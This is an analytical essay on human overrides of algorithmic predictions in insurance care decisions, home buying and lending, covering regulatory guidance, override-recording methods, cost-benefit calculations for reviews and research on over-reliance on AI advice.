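Opendoor sees the loss in its own accounts when it resells a house it overpaid for, but an insurer that stops paying for care too early saves money while the patient bears most of the harm. UnitedHealthcare ended payment for Dolores Millam's nursing home care when she still could not put weight on her broken leg. Her family kept her there and faced a bill of almost $40,000. On appeal, a judge said the insurer should cover the bill, which would otherwise have appeared in its accounts only as a saving.

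Suppose care costs $500 a day and a prediction is five days too short. If everyone follows it, the insurer saves $2,500, while the patient pays that amount or goes without the care. A prediction that is five days too long costs the insurer $2,500. An insurer that judges the tool by how much it spends on care will notice the overly long prediction and may count the short one as a success.

The insurer pays for some of its mistakes. Gary Bent went home after naviHealth's third payment denial, returned to hospital the next day and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis. Medicare Advantage covers hospital care, so a patient who returns to hospital can cost an insurer more than a few extra days in a nursing home would have. But the insurer pays nothing when a patient has a fall that needs no hospital treatment, or when a daughter spends months nursing a parent unpaid.

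Early departures could also bias later predictions. If naviHealth adds stays that it cut short to its database, nH Predict will predict shorter stays for similar patients. Its predictions could then match actual stays more closely even as they become worse estimates of how long patients need care.

An insurer has to follow patients after they leave to find the missing errors. It could approve a random share of the extensions it would otherwise refuse, then compare approved and refused patients several weeks later on hospital returns and ability to walk and dress themselves. No patient would get less care than under the existing policy, as some would if the insurer blocked a random half of clinicians' requests.

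## Rules and methods for handling overrides

Medicare's rule on individual circumstances gave naviHealth's clinicians a formal reason to depart from a prediction. No comparable rule protects the judgement of analysts at companies that buy houses or retail stock with their own money. The main US and EU rules on models apply to banks, mortgage lenders and a list of sensitive uses of AI, so iBuyers and retailers can largely decide who may override a price. They can borrow methods from lenders, who have recorded and checked overrides of credit scores for decades.

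### US guidance on bank models

In 2011 US bank regulators issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. They also warned that a model often needs revision if its override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve its results (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency [OCC], 2011).

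If an expert keeps beating the model, that is a reason to change the model. For example, if analysts repeatedly cut offers on houses beside a new motorway and resale prices show they were right, the company should add the motorway to the model's data, much as Amazon corrected its colour list.

The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) omits the earlier passage on overrides. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin that had listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners were finding. The regulators promised to ask for comments on banks'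 use of AI, but the request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Zillow's analysts had the expertise, but they could not edit the add-on or persuade anyone to remove it. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. A fixed percentage added to every offer might therefore not count as a model on its own, even though it could lose more money than an error in the underlying model.

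None of this guidance applies to Opendoor or Amazon's retail business, because neither is a bank. A bank that lends to an iBuyer could require override records as a condition of the loan, but that requirement would come from a private contract rather than the guidance.

### The rule on automated home valuations

A US rule on automated valuation models took effect on 1 October 2025. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that it covers models that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers use to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage. Secondary market issuers turn mortgages into securities. Bunting and Brown's *Final AVM Rule Affects Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Issuers* adds that the loan can be for business purposes. But there has to be a mortgage, so the rule does not cover iBuyers, although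 its name suggests that it does.

The rule does not cover an iBuyer's valuation for a cash offer, because the iBuyer is not deciding whether to lend against the house. If the iBuyer later sells the house to a buyer who takes out a mortgage, the rule can cover the lender's valuation. It could also cover valuations by the iBuyer's own mortgage business, if the iBuyer had one.

The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) requires lenders' controls to support a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, include random sample testing and reviews, and comply with laws against discrimination. The rule does not require a person to approve each estimate. Random testing and protection from conflicts of interest would also suit an iBuyer, since managers with a purchasing target have a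 reason to prefer high valuations.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general right to override. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. That person must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

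Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so Article 14's human oversight requirement will apply to many lenders. The annex does not list valuing a house for purchase or deciding how many socks to order. Unless the EU extends the list, a company that buys houses or socks on its own account can remove its reviewers without breaching Article 14.

### How lenders record overrides

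A lender that scores applicants usually sets a cut-off and approves those above it. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of a manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, defines two kinds of override. In a low-side override, the lender approves someone who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, it rejects someone who scored above it.

Overrides in each direction have their own rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off, and staff reject 40 of them. Staff also approve 20 of the 200 who score below. The high-side override rate is 40 / 800 = 5%, and the low-side rate is 20 / 200 = 10%. The overall rate of 6% doesn't show that staff approve applicants below the cut-off at twice the rate they reject those above it.

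Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) also counts changes to interest rates and fees as overrides, so the terms "low-side" and "high-side" translate fairly easily to prices. For a house buyer, paying more than the model's price is a low-side override because the buyer takes on more risk, while paying less or refusing to buy is a high-side override.

Lenders also record why staff made each change. The FDIC's manual describes three common kinds of override:

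- An informational override uses a fact that the score left out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.
- A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain applications.
- An intuitional override rests on someone's judgement.

*Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, advises lenders to give each override a reason code and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous". A specific code such as "foundation damage" lets a house buyer compare all the overrides made for that reason a year later. The FDIC notes that lenders often keep the code after the original problem has gone, so that they can still compare those loans with the rest.

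To judge low-side overrides, FICO suggests checking that the overridden loans perform no worse than loans that scored just above the cut-off. High-side overrides are harder to judge because a rejected applicant has no repayment record, so FICO suggests approving a small share of these applicants as a test. Where sale prices are public, a company that buys houses can look up what a house it refused later sold for, which is cheaper than a test, though the owner may have repaired the house in the meantime.

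The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013) requires banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to document when staff may override a borrower's grade, who approved each override and how the overridden loans performed. They must also analyse the results separately for each responsible person. A company could easily mistake luck for skill in one person's results. For example, if the profit on a house varies by about $30,000, an analyst's average over 25 overrides is uncertain by about $12,000 either way.

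Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, an online summary of European guidance, adds that banks should set a maximum override rate for each model. They should limit changes that make a loan look safer but not changes that make it look riskier. A company that buys houses could similarly limit increases to an offer but not reductions, because overpaying usually costs more than missing a purchase. But with no limit on reductions, a nervous analyst could lower offers so far that the company buys nothing.

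### What an override rate can tell a manager

Regulators have long treated a high override rate as a warning. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), another chapter of the 2007 manual, compares it to having no cut-off at all. A high rate may mean that the model is out of date, that the lender's policy no longer matches the customers it wants, or that staff distrust a sound model. The merchants at the car-parts chain rejected more than half of their tool's recommendations and reduced profit by doing so. A company cannot tell from the rate alone which explanation applies, so it also needs to compare outcomes.

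A very low override rate can also be a warning sign. The FDIC instructs examiners in its manual to follow up when a bank has almost no exceptions to its lending policy, because the policy may be too vague to violate. At a company with an adherence target like naviHealth's, a low rate may only mean that staff are afraid of missing the target.

No reliable figure separates a healthy override rate from an unhealthy one. BankersOnline, a trade website, describes a 10% limit as hearsay among lenders and says it is not in the written examination procedures. In *Pricing and UW Exception Management for FL Purpose*, a discussion on the same site, a contributor describes a bank that allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides for a six-month trial, then cut the limits to 10% and 5% after checking the results. This is only an anecdote, but the method is sensible because staff often override a new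 system more until they trust it.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that 5% of a company's offers on $400,000 homes are $40,000 too high. A review costs $150 and catches 60% of these errors. It also wrongly loses 4% of the sound offers, each worth $8,000 in profit. All these numbers are invented. The gain per offer is

*p* × *d* × *L* − *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*

where *p* is the share of offers that are too high, *d* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss avoided each time, *c* is the cost of a review, *f* is the share of sound offers lost and *V* is the profit on a sound offer. The table repeats the calculation for a $40 item with the same percentages, so that an overpayment is $4 and a sound purchase earns 80 cents.

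| | $400,000 home | $40 item |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments avoided | $1,200 | $0.12 |
| Cost of review | −$150 | −$150.00 |
| Sound purchases lost | −$304 | −$0.03 |
| Gain per offer | $746 | −$149.91 |

Reviewing the home is clearly worthwhile. Reviewing the $40 item would be worthwhile only if the review cost less than 9 cents. But the size of the decision matters more than the price of the item. An order for 10,000 of these items also commits $400,000, so with the same percentages, a $150 review of the whole order would again gain $746.

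Out of 1,000 offers, the reviewer in this example stops 30 bad ones and 38 good ones, so 44% of the objections are correct. Review is still profitable because each bad offer loses five times as much as a good one earns. A manager who judged the reviewer by the share of correct objections might end the reviews anyway.

The calculation assumes that the owner accepts a corrected offer, so catching an error saves the full $40,000. If the owner declines, the company loses the $8,000 it would have earned at the right price, which reduces the saving to $32,000 and the gain to $506.

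It also assumes that every offer leads to a purchase unless the reviewer stops it. Adverse selection makes the timing of the review matter. Suppose owners accept 60% of the offers that are too high and 20% of the sound ones. Reviewing every offer before the owner replies gains $509 per offer, again counting the full $40,000 as saved. Waiting until the owner accepts gains $626, because the company pays for only 22 reviews per 100 offers, and nearly 14% of the offers it reviews are bad instead of 5%. But owners resent a buyer who lowers an offer they have already accepted.

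The share of errors the reviewer catches matters most. In the original example, review loses money if the reviewer catches fewer than 23% of them. With a 60% catch rate, review pays as long as at least 2% of the offers are bad. A company that improves its model may therefore find that reviewing every ordinary house is no longer worthwhile, even if its reviewers are as good as before.

### An error in every offer

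Now suppose the model overvalues every home by 5%. The company pays $20,000 too much each time, so a purchase that should have earned $8,000 loses $12,000. If it buys 400 homes a week, slightly more than Opendoor averaged in the third quarter of 2026, it loses $4.8 million a week.

Reviewers who check one offer at a time will miss most of these losses. If they stop one purchase in ten, they save $480,000 a week at a cost of $60,000. The review department would look like an excellent investment, but the company would still lose more than $4.3 million a week.

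Pausing all new offers for a week would avoid the whole loss on that week's purchases. If the suspicion were wrong, the company would lose $3.2 million by missing 400 sound purchases. On these figures, it should pause offers once the chance that the error is real exceeds 40%. The threshold would be higher if a pause also left repair crews idle or drove agents to a competitor.

A small random sample of independent appraisals can reveal a large error shared across a model's prices. Suppose the appraisals differ from a sound model's prices by about $30,000 on a typical house, in either direction. The average difference across 36 houses would then vary by about $5,000, so a shared error of $20,000 would stand out. Finding a shared error of 1%, or $4,000, with similar confidence would take about 900 houses.

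The FDIC's manual calls this kind of comparison benchmarking and describes it as useful because it gives an answer before the final outcomes are known. It also warns that a difference does not prove the model wrong. The appraisers and the model both use recent sales, so both could miss a sudden fall in the market. The appraisers should not see the model's price first, or their estimates may drift towards it.

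Halting purchases cannot undo those the company has already agreed to make, as Zillow's last quarter of purchases showed. A company that can buy quickly therefore also needs to check quickly for shared errors.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The best-known summary of the older evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with that better performer, the combination tended to do worse when it was the AI and better when it was the person. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and approving a price is such a task.

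These experiments used older systems, and many of their participants were not specialists with private information. The average also obscures successes like those in the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues. The meta-analysis is good evidence that adding a reviewer does not automatically improve a decision, but it does not measure how often experienced house appraisers catch errors.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the house example, the reviewer over-relies by approving 40% of overpriced offers and under-relies by losing 4% of sound ones.

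Adherence, the share of offers a reviewer accepts, does not measure how much the reviewer's decisions gain or lose the company. The reviewer in the example accepts 93.2% of offers and gains the company $746 per offer reviewed. Someone who rejected 6.8% of offers at random would have the same adherence but would lose the company $531 per offer.

Over-reliance remains a problem with newer AI. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions on which confidence was low. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The advice improved accuracy overall, but it helped less when the AI was wrong, which is when a price reviewer is most needed.

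When people in the same experiment answered separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer, the same imbalance did not appear. For a house, a reviewer could judge the condition of the roof or choose the most comparable sales, and the software could then combine the answers. The second car-parts experiment used a related approach, in which merchants adjusted only the forecast.

Other remedies make the reviewer think before agreeing with the AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier work on delaying the AI's recommendation and on asking people to decide first. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such prompts, known as cognitive forcing functions, have reduced over-reliance.

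Having reviewers price a house before they see the model's price takes longer, but it can still be worth the money. Suppose a reviewer who sees the model's price from the start catches 30% of errors at a cost of $150, while one who first prices the house alone catches 60% at a cost of $300. If both lose 4% of sound offers, the quick review gains $146 per offer and the slow one $596. These catch rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. It could add offers with deliberate errors to the reviewers' queue and count how many they find, as long as someone removes those offers before they reach a seller.

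The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. *Framing an AI with Values* concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce it and can increase it by making the AI seem more trustworthy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites work in which explanations that were easy to digest did reduce it. These findings are compatible if an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier. For example, a reviewer who sees a list of three comparable sales with photographs can notice that one of the houses has a swimming pool, but can't check anything from a sentence saying that the model considered local market conditions.

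Catching a model's error is useful only if the reviewer's change is better than the model's answer. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction, whose officers could override a statistical estimate of their risk of reoffending. It found that the overrides did not improve predictions. This does not show that each override was a mistake, because officers may override for reasons other than accuracy, such as a policy of watching certain offenders more closely.

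### Six ways to organise overrides

Most companies will need more than one of the following designs, because none of them catches both a defect in a single house, such as a cracked foundation, and a model that overvalues every house.

| Design | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Private information about one purchase, including facts nobody anticipated | Staff make many small changes that add noise |
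| Override with reasons | The same facts, plus patterns that reveal a fault in the model | Staff choose vague codes, or accept a bad price to avoid the paperwork |
| Limits on size | Large mistakes and favours by staff | The limit blocks the rare large correction that was right |
| Second approval | Careless or self-interested changes | The approver signs without checking, or the delay loses the purchase |
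| Random audit | Shared errors and differences between reviewers | Results arrive late, miss rare defects or reach nobody who will act |
| Authority to stop all purchases | Continuing losses from a shared error | The person in charge has a purchasing target, or stops too often |

Letting staff override a model freely works best when they have information the model lacks and share in the results of their decisions. Car dealers who set rates for risky borrowers had the information but did not share in the results.

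Asking reviewers to explain their overrides is easy and produces the records that lenders rely on. But it can bias decisions towards the model's price, as it may have done at Amazon, because accepting a price takes less work than justifying a change. A company could reduce this bias by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of accepted prices, so that reviewers save less work by accepting prices without checking them.

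A limit on the size of overrides needs particular care with houses, because the most valuable overrides are often the largest. If an analyst may change a $400,000 offer by no more than 2.5%, they can remove only $10,000 of a $40,000 overpayment. Letting the analyst refuse the purchase solves this problem while still limiting how far they can raise an offer. A limit on the number of overrides fails when errors cluster, as they can after a flood, because an analyst who has used up the month's allowance would have to approve houses with wet basements.

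The value of adding a second reviewer depends on whether either reviewer can stop a purchase alone or both must agree. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, each with the abilities and costs in the original example. If either can stop a purchase, and the second reviews only offers the first has passed, they catch 84% of the overpriced offers. The gain rises only from $746 to $794, because they also lose more sound purchases and cost more. If both must agree to stop a purchase, they catch only 36%, and the gain falls to $548.

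In practice, reviewers are seldom independent. If the second reviewer reads the first one's notes and always agrees, the company pays for nearly twice as many reviews and catches nothing more, so the gain drops to $606. naviHealth's physicians similarly depended on files that case managers had assembled. A second approval is therefore most useful for overrides that raise the price, because the main danger there is a reviewer who wants the deal to go through.

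Of these designs, only random audits can show how many errors everyone else misses. Auditors should check prices that staff accepted as well as those they changed, because staff who rely too much on the algorithm accept its errors and leave no override to inspect. A sample of 36 houses can reveal a 5% error shared across houses, but it will probably include none with a defect that affects one house in 1,000. Someone also needs to be responsible for acting on the findings. At Zillow, the add-ons continued despite the analyst's look-back reviews.

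Authority to stop all purchases has the same weakness if the manager responsible for volume holds it. A company could instead set the condition in advance, for example by pausing new offers whenever the average in a random sample is more than 3% above independent appraisals. Someone outside the purchasing team would have to approve the restart. With samples of 36 houses and the variation assumed earlier, a sound model would trigger a pause by chance less than 1% of the time, while a model that overvalued every home by 5% would trigger one more than 90% of the time.
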